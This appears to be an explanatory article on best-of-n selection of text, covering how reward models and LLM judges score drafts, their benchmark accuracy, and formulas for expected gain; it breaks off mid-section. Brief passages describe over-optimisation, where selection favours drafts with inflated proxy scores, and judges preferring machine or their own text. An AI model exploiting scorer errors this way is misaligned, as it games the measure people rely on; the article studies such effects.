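# Best-of-n selection for written text: generating many drafts with a language model and choosing one with a learned scorer

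## What is best-of-n selection of text, and where does it come from?

Best-of-n selection is a way of getting better text from a language model without changing the model. The model writes several drafts of the same text, a second program scores each draft, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Here *n* is the number of drafts, so best-of-16 means keeping one draft out of sixteen. The second program is usually also a language model, adapted to predict how people would rate a text. Some authors call the method reranking or rejection sampling. Researchers have tried it on summaries, stories, fact-checking notes, email subject lines and political messages.

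### How one prompt gives many drafts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The program draws one token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and adds it to the text. It then computes new probabilities for the longer text and draws again, until the text ends.

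A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and each draw changes the probabilities for the tokens after it. A letter that opens with "Dear" will continue differently from one that opens with "Please". Sending the same prompt twice therefore usually produces two different texts. Best-of-n depends on this variation, because there would be no reason to choose between identical drafts.

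A setting called temperature controls how much the drafts vary. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines a temperature of *t* as raising each probability to the power 1/*t* and then rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If the four words above were the only options, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 44% to 58% and lower "that" from 8% to 2%. A temperature of 2 would lower "all" to 35% and raise "that" to 15%. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so all *n* drafts would in principle be identical.

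Setting the temperature too high can garble the text. OpenAI's models accept values from 0 to 2, and in pretests for *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), some responses at about 1.6 and above began sensibly and then turned into odd symbols and scraps of other languages. Raising the temperature may also do little to vary the style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that temperature had no systematic effect on style. Texts from one model clustered together at every setting, though their meaning could still vary. Someone who wants a plain draft and an ornate draft among the candidates would probably do better to ask for both in the prompts.

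Having a model do its intermediate reasoning in languages other than English can also make its outputs more varied. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a mix of languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much diversity as English alone at 2.0. Such alternatives matter more now that some models have no temperature control. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting.

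### The procedure

Call the language model that writes the drafts the generator, and the model that rates them the scorer. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample *n* drafts, y₁ to yₙ, from the generator, all for the same prompt x.
2. Have the scorer compute a number r(x, yᵢ) for each draft.
3. Return the draft with the highest number.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, put the choice into one line, which in slightly different notation reads:

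ŷ = arg max r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

Here "arg max" means the draft with the highest score, not the score itself. The score depends on the prompt x as well as the draft, because a well-written text for the wrong task should score badly.

In an invented example, a building manager asks for a short notice telling residents that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 am to noon while a plumber replaces a valve. The generator writes four drafts. The last column gives the average rating out of ten from residents who read all four, which the manager would not normally have.

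| Draft | Text | Score | Residents' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No water Tuesday 9–12. Valve replacement. | −0.6 | 4.9 |
| 2 | The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 am to noon while a plumber replaces a valve. Fill a jug beforehand if you need one. | 1.1 | 7.8 |
| 3 | Dear residents, please be advised that the water will be off on Tuesday from 9 am to noon for essential valve work. We apologise for any inconvenience and thank you for your patience. | 1.6 | 7.0 |
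| 4 | On Tuesday a plumber is replacing a valve, so expect some disruption to the water between 9 am and noon. | 0.2 | 6.1 |

Best-of-4 returns draft 3. A single draft would have been rated 6.45 on average, so selection helped, but it did not choose draft 2, which the residents liked best.

### The score and what it stands for

Researchers call the scorer a reward model. It usually learns from comparisons in which people read two texts written for the same task and pick the better one. Training adjusts the scorer until its scores match those choices as closely as possible. Only the differences between scores are meaningful. In the usual statistical model, which Liu and colleagues describe, draft 3's lead of 0.5 over draft 2 means a predicted chance of about 62% that a reader would pick draft 3.

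That number is a *proxy score* because it stands in for people's own judgement. That judgement, here the residents' ratings, is the *true quality*. The two differ on draft 3, perhaps because the people whose choices trained the scorer liked courteous openings more than the residents do.

Real scorers make similar errors. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained scorers on human comparisons of short summaries of Reddit posts. They warn that such a scorer has limited capacity and has learned from a small number of comparisons over a narrow range of summaries. Their scorers tended to favour longer summaries. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, human judges chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger scorer rated it higher only 62.6% of the time. In about two cases out of five, the same scorer also rated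 a post's title typed twice above the title typed once.

Errors like these do more damage when the scorer is used to select text than when it is only used to predict. Liu and colleagues write the true value of a text as the learned score plus an error term. Picking the top score favours good drafts, but it also favours drafts whose scores are too high, and a larger *n* makes finding one more likely. Strong enough selection can make the text worse, which is called over-optimisation.

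### Neighbouring methods

Several other techniques also use extra computing to get a better answer. In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and the user takes the most common answer. This suits arithmetic, where thirty runs out of forty may end in the same number. It rarely helps with a text such as a notice, because four drafts will hardly ever be the same.

A user can also ask the generator to revise its own draft. Liu and colleagues describe a well-known example, Constitutional AI, in which a model writes a response, criticises it against a list of written principles and rewrites it. Revision needs no separate scorer and may produce improvements that no first draft had, but each version depends on the one before. Best-of-n never alters a draft, so if all *n* share a fault, the returned text has it too. Its drafts are independent, though, so a computer can write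 them all at once.

Reinforcement learning uses the same kind of scorer to change the generator itself. Training adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring text more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Afterwards, a single draft is enough. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days, to train their larger model this way. Best-of-n selection avoids this training but requires generating *n* drafts for each text.

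### From overgeneration to reward models

Generating many candidate texts and choosing one is an older idea than large language models. In the 1990s, programs that turned data or abstract meanings into sentences relied on hand-written rules that needed enormous amounts of linguistic detail. Langkilde and Knight (1998), in *Generation that Exploits Corpus-Based Statistical Knowledge*, instead used loose rules in a system named Nitrogen, building on a 1995 proposal by Knight and Hatzivassiloglou. Given an input meaning that some dogs eat a bone, Nitrogen generated "The dogs ate the bone", "Dogs will eat a bone", "The bones were eaten by dogs" and many more variants. It stored them in a lattice, a network of words in which every path is a sentence, and one lattice could hold trillions of sentences. A ranker then chose the path whose neighbouring words most often occur together in a large collection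 of English.

This made translation from Japanese easier. A Japanese noun often does not show whether it is singular or plural, so Nitrogen generated both forms and used word statistics to choose between them. But those statistics measured only how fluent each pair of adjacent words was, and they did not include any human ratings.

*SPoT*, a 2001 paper by Walker, Rambow and Rogati on a spoken travel-booking system, introduced human ratings. The system often had to confirm several facts and ask a question in one turn, and there were many ways to divide that content into sentences. For each of 100 turns, a deliberately crude generator produced up to 20 random arrangements, 1,868 in all. Two expert judges rated every arrangement from 1 to 5. They gave a 5 to one that put everything into a single question, and a 2 to one that began "Leaving in September. Leaving on the 1st." A learning algorithm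 then learned from the ratings which grammatical features were associated with good and bad arrangements, and ranked arrangements for turns outside its training data.

The arrangements that the learned ranker put first had an average rating of 4.56, compared with 2.76 for a random choice and 4.82 for the best available arrangement, so the ranker closed about 87% of the gap between chance and perfect selection. This was easier because the generator was crude. Many of its candidates were plainly bad, and a ranker gained a lot just by avoiding them. The same two judges also supplied the ratings for both training and testing. However, Walker and colleagues ran a separate test with 60 people, who rated the system's choices about as highly as the output of hand-crafted templates. Engineers had refined those templates over a long period, while the judging used to build the ranker took about three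 person-days.

The modern form applies this design to large language models. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues had a model with 1.3 billion parameters write up to 2,048 summaries of a post at temperature 0.7, and kept the one with the highest score. They did this partly to compare scorers, by asking people to judge the summaries selected with each one. One scorer was ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. As the number of summaries to choose from grew, human preference for those selected with ROUGE peaked earlier, and at a substantially lower level, than for those selected with the learned scorers. The researchers also found that selection and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average score.

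*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) extended best-of-*n* selection from summaries of a sentence or two to paragraph-length answers. The generator was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, further trained to search the web and cite what it found. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team trained the scorer on about 16,000 human comparisons and sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers per question. With the largest generator and *n* = 64, human judges preferred the selected answer to an unselected one from the same generator 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same scorer, without selection, produced answers that judges preferred to the generator's unselected answers 58% of the time. Combining the two methods did little better than selection alone.

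The selected answers also won 56% of comparisons with answers by people using the same browsing tool, and 69% of comparisons with the forum's highest-voted answers. The 69% figure is less reliable because judges could often have guessed which answer came from the model. The team removed citations and hired new judges for that test, but the answers still differed in style.

The 68% win rate is the best measure of the effect of selection, because the generator is the same on both sides. But each of the 64 candidates came from its own browsing session, so the scorer was choosing between different research as well as different wording. Nakano and colleagues suggest this may be one reason selection beat reinforcement learning. Generators have also improved greatly since 2021, so the win rates are weak evidence of how much selection adds to a current model's writing.

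### Why writing is a hard case

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, for example by running tests on computer code or verifying a sum. Selection is then simple, because the system can generate candidates until one passes. Liu and colleagues point out that such checks capture only a narrow part of quality and do not cover tone or style. A script could confirm that the water notice gives the day and the hours, but drafts 2, 3 and 4 would all pass, and the manager would still have to choose among them.

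Readers make that choice, and they don't always agree. In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues found that two researchers picked the same summary 73% of the time and two paid labellers 72%, where chance would give 50%, even though they had detailed instructions and the texts were very short. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time when one summary came from a model and the other from a person, but about 65% when both came from a single model trained by reinforcement learning. Best-of-n always compares drafts from a single generator, so it relies on the comparisons people agree on least, and the scorer has the least consistent judgements to learn from.

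Some of the disagreement is noise that more effort would remove. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing a comparison, and taking the majority view of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Other disagreement reflects differences in what people want from a text. Liu and colleagues ask whether a scorer should aim at the average reader, a particular group or each person separately. Whether draft 3 of the water notice was a mistake depends on the answer, because residents who value formality might have rated it highest.

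## How is a scorer of writing trained, and how well does it agree with readers?

A scorer learns from people's judgements of texts, which may be choices between two texts, numerical ratings or corrections. These may come from professional writers, Reddit users or website visitors. The form of the judgements largely determines how the scorer works, and their source determines whose taste it predicts. The source seems to matter more, because some scorers that agree with one group's judgements three times out of four have done no better than guessing on another group's.

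### Learning from choices

The usual way to learn from choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It converts the scores of texts A and B into the probability that a reader picks A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training then needs a measure of how badly the scores fit each choice, which is called the loss:

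loss = −ln P(chosen text over rejected text)

Suppose a resident picks draft 2 of the water notice, which has a score of 1.1, over draft 3, which has 1.6. Based on the scores, the probability of that choice was 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 38%, so the loss is 0.97. If the resident had picked draft 3, the loss would have been 0.47. Training adjusts the scorer's parameters slightly to raise draft 2's score and lower draft 3's. The strength of the training signal on each score is proportional to the predicted probability that the resident would pick draft 3, here 62%. A pair that the scorer already ranks correctly with a lead of 3 has almost no effect. Because the same parameters produce every score, the adjustment may also lower the scores of other notices that begin "Dear residents".

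A lead in score reflects how many readers would choose a text, not necessarily how much they like it. Draft 3's lead of 0.5 could equally mean that everyone in a building slightly favours it but wavers from day to day, or that 62% of residents strongly favour it and 38% strongly dislike it.

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained scorers of this kind on short stories. They gave open language models a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a story into a single number, then adjusted all the parameters to reduce the loss. The largest scorers, with about 8 billion parameters, took up to a day to train on one machine with eight graphics processors.

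### Learning from ratings

A scorer can also learn to predict a rating directly. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) introduces the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM), which takes a paragraph and outputs a number from 1 to 10. Training reduces the squared difference between that number and the paragraph's rating. One paragraph in the data has a rating of 3.3 before editing and 7.0 afterwards. If the model gave the unedited version 5.0, the error would be 1.7 and the loss, which is the square of the error, would be 2.89.

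Unlike choices, ratings record how far apart two texts are, but they depend on raters using the scale in the same way. On Chakrabarty and colleagues' own benchmark, where guessing would score 50%, a version of their scorer trained only on choices reached 67.7%, one trained only on ratings reached 73.4%, and one trained on both reached 74.3%. Below, WQRM refers to the version trained on both.

### Scorers that write, and LLM judges

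A generative scorer keeps the language model's ability to write. It reads two texts and picks the better one by answering "A" or "B", sometimes after writing a comparison of the two, called a rationale.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, trained a scorer in two stages. They started with more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, each labelled with a professional screenwriter's choice but no reasons. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each pair twice, with the order swapped, and explained its choices. For the first stage, the researchers kept the roughly 1,400 pairs on which both choices matched the screenwriter's, and trained the scorer to imitate Gemini's explanations and choices. In the second stage, the scorer wrote several explanations for each of the remaining pairs, and for further pairs on which several language models agreed. Reinforcement learning made the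 explanations that ended in the right choice more likely.

An LLM judge does the same job without this training or any labelled data. The user describes the task in a prompt and asks which text is better. The judge's answer depends partly on the wording of the prompt and the order of the texts. Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts, chose among them using a separate set of stories, and averaged each judge's results over both orders.

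Comparing texts two at a time is awkward for best-of-n selection. A Bradley–Terry or rating scorer reads 16 drafts once each and returns 16 numbers. A scorer that only compares pairs needs 15 comparisons for a knockout tournament, or 120 to compare every pair of drafts. Both figures double if it reads each pair in both orders.

Studies disagree on whether the extra work improves judgements. On 500 pairs judged by screenwriters, where chance is 50%, Li and colleagues' largest generative scorer reached 68.3% accuracy, while a Bradley–Terry scorer built from the same base model reached 54.1%. Fein and colleagues found the two designs about equal. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how scorers handle differing preferences, reports the opposite result for writing, with 67.7% accuracy on pairs for its best scorer with a single numerical output and 62.4% for a generative one.

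### Do rationales help?

Training a scorer to use written rationales has had mixed results. In *LitBench*, Fein and colleagues' generative scorer agreed with readers about 78% of the time when it gave only the letter of its choice, but 72% when it first wrote a rationale, which it had learned to do from examples by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Chance was 50%. Rationales helped when Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a version of Llama, an open model from Meta. It scored 57.6% after training on pairs alone, and 67% to 70% when the training data also included rationales by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

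How a scorer learns to write its rationales may be part of the explanation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model on the *LitBench* stories. Before training, it picked the right story 60.0% of the time. Imitating a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. At every model size they tried, scorers that reasoned after this kind of training were more accurate than scorers that gave only a verdict. Li and colleagues saw a smaller gain, from 63.1% after imitation to 68.3% after reinforcement learning.

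This makes sense, because imitation rewards a rationale for resembling a good critique, whether or not it helps to reach the right verdict. The *LitBench* result is therefore evidence against copied rationales more than against reasoning in general. However, the 83.2% measures agreement with another scorer, not with readers, and that scorer matched Reddit votes 79% of the time. Higher accuracy also did not make these scorers more useful for training a generator. Scorers that gave only a verdict usually produced better generators, at least according to the same learned scorer.

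### What the labels measure

WQRM's training data come from LAMP, which the same three researchers introduced in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024). Professional writers made more than 8,000 edits to model-written paragraphs of 150 to 400 words. LAMP contains 1,282 pairs of drafts and edited versions, 1,000 of which were used for training. In one pair, the weaker paragraph likens a mother's recovery to "a delicate bloom unfurling in the wake of a harsh winter", while the stronger one says she slowly emerged from her grief.

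Both versions of each paragraph in LAMP tell the same story, so a scorer can learn from them to recognise clichés and over-explanation but has little chance to learn which of two plots is better. WQRM does seem to have learned to recognise such flaws in fine detail. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied the writers' edits to test paragraphs one at a time, the median WQRM score rose by 0.2 with each edit, although training had included only unedited and fully edited versions.

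*LitBench* compares pairs of stories by their upvotes on a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. Votes are plentiful but depend on more than the writing. An early story has longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the later one. They also required at least ten votes for each story and a clear gap between the two. The more popular story was the longer one in 65% of the resulting pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted popularity. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. Scorers trained on much larger sets with fewer of these filters were less accurate. Their accuracy levelled off at 65% without the timing rule and at 70% without the length correction.

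The votes still reflect the taste of one community. Winning stories often had a twist or a joke. In one, a singer finishes to thunderous applause, then pours out the shampoo and washes her hair. Fein and colleagues found that witty dialogue and references to the story as a story tended to help a story win, while long explanations of an invented world tended to hurt its chances. A scorer for company newsletters probably should not use these preferences.

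Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled about 100,000 pairs of texts to train a scorer called StoryReward. Only about 6,000 pairs rest on how many people read or upvoted each story, although *STORYALIGN* describes the data as capturing real human preferences. In about 30,000, the researchers treated a human-written story as better than a copy that a language model had deliberately damaged, for instance by changing the ending. In another 10,000, two models continued a story, and the researchers assumed that the model shown the human author's continuation wrote the better one. They checked each of these two assumptions on 20 examples. A language model chose the winner in the remaining pairs, which are more than half of the total.

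Crowd votes come from sites such as LM Arena, where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. The voters are people who wanted the text, but they may vote for any reason, including length, layout or how closely the reply followed an unusual request.

### Accuracy on the main benchmarks

To test WQRM, Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five sets of comparisons into a Writing Quality benchmark with 4,729 judgements. Four of the sets list every pair twice, once in each order, so the benchmark has about 3,300 different pairs. The table gives the percentage of judgements each system matched. Guessing would match 50%. Skywork is a general-purpose scorer, Pangram is a commercial detector of AI-written text, and o3 and GPT-4o are OpenAI models that served as untrained judges.

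| Set (judgements) | Texts compared | WQRM | Skywork | Pangram | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror (1,120) | Published author and AI imitation | 99.8 | 90.3 | 100.0 | 67.7 | 7.5 |
| Art or Artifice (144) | Stories by published authors and AI | 80.6 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 85.4 | 56.2 |
| LAMP test set (1,206) | AI draft, AI edit and expert edit | 72.6 | 54.2 | 56.5 | 41.4 | 37.8 |
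| Style Mimic (300) | Published author and student imitation | 67.3 | 34.0 | 47.3 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| LM Arena (1,959) | Two AI replies | 51.0 | 55.8 | 48.4 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| Average of the five sets | | 74.3 | 60.5 | 65.0 | 64.3 | 40.9 |

WQRM's 74.3% is the best result, but it somewhat overstates the scorer's agreement with readers. The average gives the 144 judgements in Art or Artifice as much weight as the 1,959 from LM Arena. Counting every judgement equally would lower WQRM to about 70%. In Synthetic Mirror and Style Mimic, nobody compared the texts, and the benchmark counts the published author's text as the better one. A program that recognises AI text can therefore get a perfect score on Synthetic Mirror without assessing quality, as Pangram did. Across the other four sets, WQRM averages 68% and o3 averages 63%.

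The LAMP test set, in which three professional writers ranked versions of the same paragraph, is probably the most relevant row for best-of-n selection. WQRM scored 72.6% on it, well above the general scorer's 54.2%, but the paragraphs closely resemble WQRM's training data.

On *LitBench*'s own test set, where chance is again 50%, the best trained scorers reached 78%. The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%, and several other large commercial and open models scored between 70% and 71%. Judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored only 58% to 60%, so training made a large difference at that size.

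In Xia and colleagues' benchmark, StoryRMB, a scorer must pick the preferred story out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best existing model, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%, and the version of StoryReward built on the open model Qwen scored 75.0%. These percentages can't be compared directly with results on pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 75% on four stories would correspond to about 90% on pairs if the three rejected stories were equally good.

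StoryRMB may be easier because of how its winners were chosen. Four language models ranked the stories for each prompt. If their rankings largely agreed, a majority vote set the order and people checked it. Otherwise, people ranked the stories themselves. Many of the 1,133 items therefore have winners that the models could easily identify. Scorers trained on language models' choices, as StoryReward partly was, may also have an advantage because language models helped label the test.

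Agreement is much lower on a benchmark that removes obvious differences between the texts. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese, excluding texts with serious grammatical errors, factual mistakes or a large difference in length. Trained evaluators had scored every text for creativity, style and emotional effect. On average, scorers with a single numerical output agreed with the evaluators 52.7% of the time and LLM judges 53.9%, where chance is 50%. The 52.7% figure may be slightly off, because two unrelated scorers have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

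Ying and colleagues also report 81.8% for generative scorers that reason before they answer, but only one of the three scored that high, and only on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the other two scored between 50% and 63%. This is an impressive result for one model, but weak evidence that reasoning solves the problem.

### Transfer between kinds of writing

A scorer trained on one of these sets of labels often fails to do even moderately well on the others, which suggests that the labels are not all rough measurements of the same quality. On StoryRMB, WQRM chose the right story 24.0% of the time, where chance is 25%. It was also at chance on LM Arena's crowd votes, with 51.0%.

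Fein and colleagues got similar results from the opposite test, in which they ran their best scorer, trained on Reddit votes, on Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of the five sets and 67% on the fifth, Style Mimic, the only set in which people wrote both texts. The higher score is consistent with the scorer's training, which used only human-written stories.

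Crowd votes are noisy, but o3 agreed with them 59.6% of the time, clearly above chance, so noise can't fully explain these failures. The votes contain a pattern that WQRM has not learned. A reader who votes for the more entertaining reply is judging something different from an editor who deletes a cliché, and a scorer can match one's judgments without matching the other's.

Some of the rest may be due to unfamiliar texts, because WQRM was trained on single paragraphs and StoryRMB contains whole stories. Length alone probably doesn't explain it, since WQRM reached 80.6% on Art or Artifice, whose stories run to 1,500 words or more. But that set uses only 12 prompts and includes published stories from the *New Yorker*, which WQRM may identify as human writing.

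WQRM also transfers weakly to tasks that sound close to its purpose, such as identifying "slop", a common name for the low-quality AI text that LAMP's editors were trying to fix. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), WQRM's scores had a correlation of only 0.25 with people's judgements of whether news articles were slop, and 0.15 for a second collection, MS MARCO. Their correlation with the number of faults people marked in the news articles was higher, at 0.48.

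All this suggests that "writing quality" is too broad a target for one scorer. Neither a scorer's label nor a high score on a general benchmark is more than weak evidence that it will suit a particular text. The Skywork scorer gets 93% on RewardBench, a popular test of general-purpose scorers, but 60.5% on the Writing Quality benchmark. The building manager would learn more by asking residents to compare 100 pairs of notices from the same generator and counting how often the scorer agrees with them. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 75% agreement from chance.

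### A preference for machine-written text

Many LLM judges rate machine-written text above human writing that experts would be expected to prefer. On Synthetic Mirror, GPT-4o chose the published author over an AI imitation 7.5% of the time, compared with 25.8% for OpenAI's o1 and 31.5% for DeepSeek-R1. In one example, a language model praised the emotional depth of its own paragraph and chose it over a passage by the Nobel laureate Annie Ernaux.

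Scorers can also favour machine-written text over human writing. Xia and colleagues found that existing scorers and judges did markedly worse on StoryRMB when the better story was written by a human. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of how LLM judges assess summaries, cites earlier findings that models often favour machine output over human output, and their own output over other models'.

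The tendency depends on training, though. On Synthetic Mirror, WQRM chose the published author's text 99.8% of the time and Skywork did so 90.3% of the time, and StoryReward did better than other scorers on human-written stories. Chakrabarty and colleagues later added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors, each rated 10, to WQRM's training data. The new version scored other passages by such authors far above AI text. The researchers see this as a sign that the scorer generalises, but it may partly have learned to give human writing high scores.

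A judge that prefers the style that makes machine text recognisable would tend to pick the most typical draft of the batch. A uniform bonus for machine text would not affect the choice in best-of-n selection, since all the drafts are machine-written, but some drafts have more of that style than others. Some evidence for such a preference comes from work cited in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which found that LLM judges give higher scores than people do to text that the judge can easily predict.

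One suspected cause is post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant and also makes its writing more uniform. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* compared judges before and after this stage. When judges were asked which story was better, post-training did not raise any judge's preference for the more predictable story by even one percentage point. But when they were asked which story was more creative, every post-trained judge failed a basic competence check that the original models had passed. It may therefore be safer to ask a judge for the better draft than for the more creative one.

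### Newer judges and the limits of agreement

The LLM judges in these benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. On the Writing Quality benchmark, GPT-4o scored 40.9% and o3 scored 64.3%, so a current model might well beat WQRM there without extra training. But progress has been uneven. On Ying and colleagues' English pairs, a high-effort version of o3 scored 48.1%, slightly below chance, while Doubao 1.5 Pro, an older and simpler model from ByteDance, scored 68.7%.

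Trained scorers have improved less. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% agreement for a generative scorer, on a benchmark where Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets 73.1% and other trained scorers about 78%, the same figures as on *LitBench*. Raychev and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter scorer, four times the size of *LitBench*'s best, reached 79% on a different selection of the same stories. Reddit votes may not be predictable much beyond this level.

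LLM judges already do well at checking whether a text meets stated requirements. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), an untrained judge with 72 billion parameters scored 93.6 on a measure of correlation, compared with 94.6 for a specially trained scorer with 7 billion and 95.7 for people. An LLM judge would probably reject a water notice that leaves out the time, but choosing between two notices that both include it is harder.

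People also agree much less about taste than about requirements. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three raters each scored the same 100 pieces. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.23 for craft and 0.04 for originality. An automated score correlated with the raters' average at 0.62 for craft but only 0.44 for originality. The average score from three raters who barely agree is unreliable, so part of that gap comes from the human ratings and would remain even with a much better scorer.

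## How much can choosing among n drafts improve the text?

The gain from best-of-n selection depends on how many drafts there are, how much they differ in quality, and how well the scorer ranks drafts written for the same task. With some simplifying assumptions, a short calculation can combine these three factors into a rough forecast of the gain before anyone pays for a trial with readers.

### With a perfect scorer

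Suppose first that the scorer ranks drafts exactly as readers would. The user keeps the best of *n* drafts, and a reader compares it with one fresh draft from the same generator. That makes *n* + 1 drafts, and each is equally likely to be the best. The fresh draft wins only if it is the best of them all, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1), so:

win rate of the chosen draft = n / (n + 1)

If there are no ties, the best of *n* drafts beats a fresh draft from the same generator with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 80% for *n* = 4, 94% for *n* = 16 and 99% for *n* = 100. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is an upper limit, because ties lower the win rate. If a generator could write only two texts, each half the time, even perfect selection from unlimited drafts would have a win rate of 75%, because half of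 the fresh drafts would be identical to the chosen one and each tie counts as half a win.

A win rate doesn't show how much better the chosen draft is. To estimate that, suppose that readers' ratings of the generator's drafts for one task follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The best of *n* drafts is then expected to be rated *s* × E(n) higher than the average draft, where E(n) is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. E(n) is about 0.56 for two drafts, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. The residents' ratings of the four water notices have a standard deviation of about 1.24 points, so choosing the best of 16 such notices would improve on the average notice by about 2.2 points on a scale of ten.

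### With an imperfect scorer

Now let *c* be the within-task correlation, which measures how closely scores follow quality among drafts for the same task. If a draft's score is one standard deviation above average, its expected quality is *c* standard deviations above average. The highest of *n* scores is on average E(n) standard deviations above the mean, which gives:

expected gain = c × s × E(n)

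With 16 drafts and *c* = 0.5, the gain is 0.88 *s*, or about 1.1 points for the water notices. With a perfect scorer, the gain would be 1.77 *s*, so *c* is also the fraction of a perfect scorer's gain that a given scorer achieves.

The win rate also falls, because the chosen draft's quality now depends partly on luck. The win rate becomes the average of Φ(cM / √(2 − c²)), where M is the largest of *n* standard normal draws and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below z.

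| Drafts | E(n) | Win rate, perfect scorer | Win rate, c = 0.5 | Gain, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% | 58% | 0.28 s |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 65% | 0.51 s |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 74% | 0.88 s |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 83% | 1.25 s |

The user can't measure the difference between the two win rates with the scorer alone. If the same scorer compares drafts chosen by best-of-16 with fresh ones, the chosen drafts will win 94% of the time even if *c* is zero. For a meaningful win rate, the user needs readers, or at least a separate judge, to compare the drafts.

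The same calculation can estimate *c* from a measured win rate. In the WebGPT experiment, human judges preferred the answer selected from 64 to an unselected one 68% of the time, which implies a *c* of about 0.28 under these assumptions. This is the scorer's correlation with a single judge's reaction, which is affected by personal taste and lapses of attention. Its correlation with the average reader's reaction was probably higher.

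E(n) grows slowly. For large *n* it is close to √(2 ln n), a term that *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also uses in approximating best-of-n's strength. When *c* is 0.5, doubling the number of drafts from 16 to 32 adds about 0.15 *s*. Raising *c* from 0.5 to 0.6 at *n* = 16 adds 0.18 *s*, and matching that gain with *c* at 0.5 would take about 36 drafts in total. Someone who already generates 16 drafts would therefore often gain more by improving the scorer than by adding drafts. The formula assumes that the scorer's errors are normally distributed. If very large errors are more common than that, the gain can shrink or even reverse as *n* grows.

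### Converting accuracy into correlation

Developers of scorers usually report pairwise accuracy, not correlation. For any two drafts, the difference in score and the difference in quality are also normally distributed, with the same correlation *c*. The scorer is right when both differences have the same sign, which happens with probability:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(c) / π

An accuracy of 75% therefore means a *c* of about 0.71, and the *c* of 0.5 in the table corresponds to an accuracy of 67%. Even a scorer that is right only 60% of the time has a *c* of 0.31, so it obtains nearly a third of the gain that a perfect scorer would.

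Disagreement among readers makes a scorer look worse than it is. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, for example, researchers comparing summaries from a single model agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. Suppose that each person's reaction is a shared judgement plus individual noise. By the same formula, 65% agreement means a correlation of 0.45 between two people and 0.67 between one person and the shared judgement. A scorer that predicted the shared judgement perfectly would match one person's choices only about 74% of the time.

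### Agreement across tasks and within them

A more common problem is that the scorer looks better on test data than it will be in use. Landesberg (2026) measured this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. Each prompt had four serious answers, three from versions of one Llama model and one from a larger Llama model. OpenAI's GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these ratings with reference scores supplied with the data.

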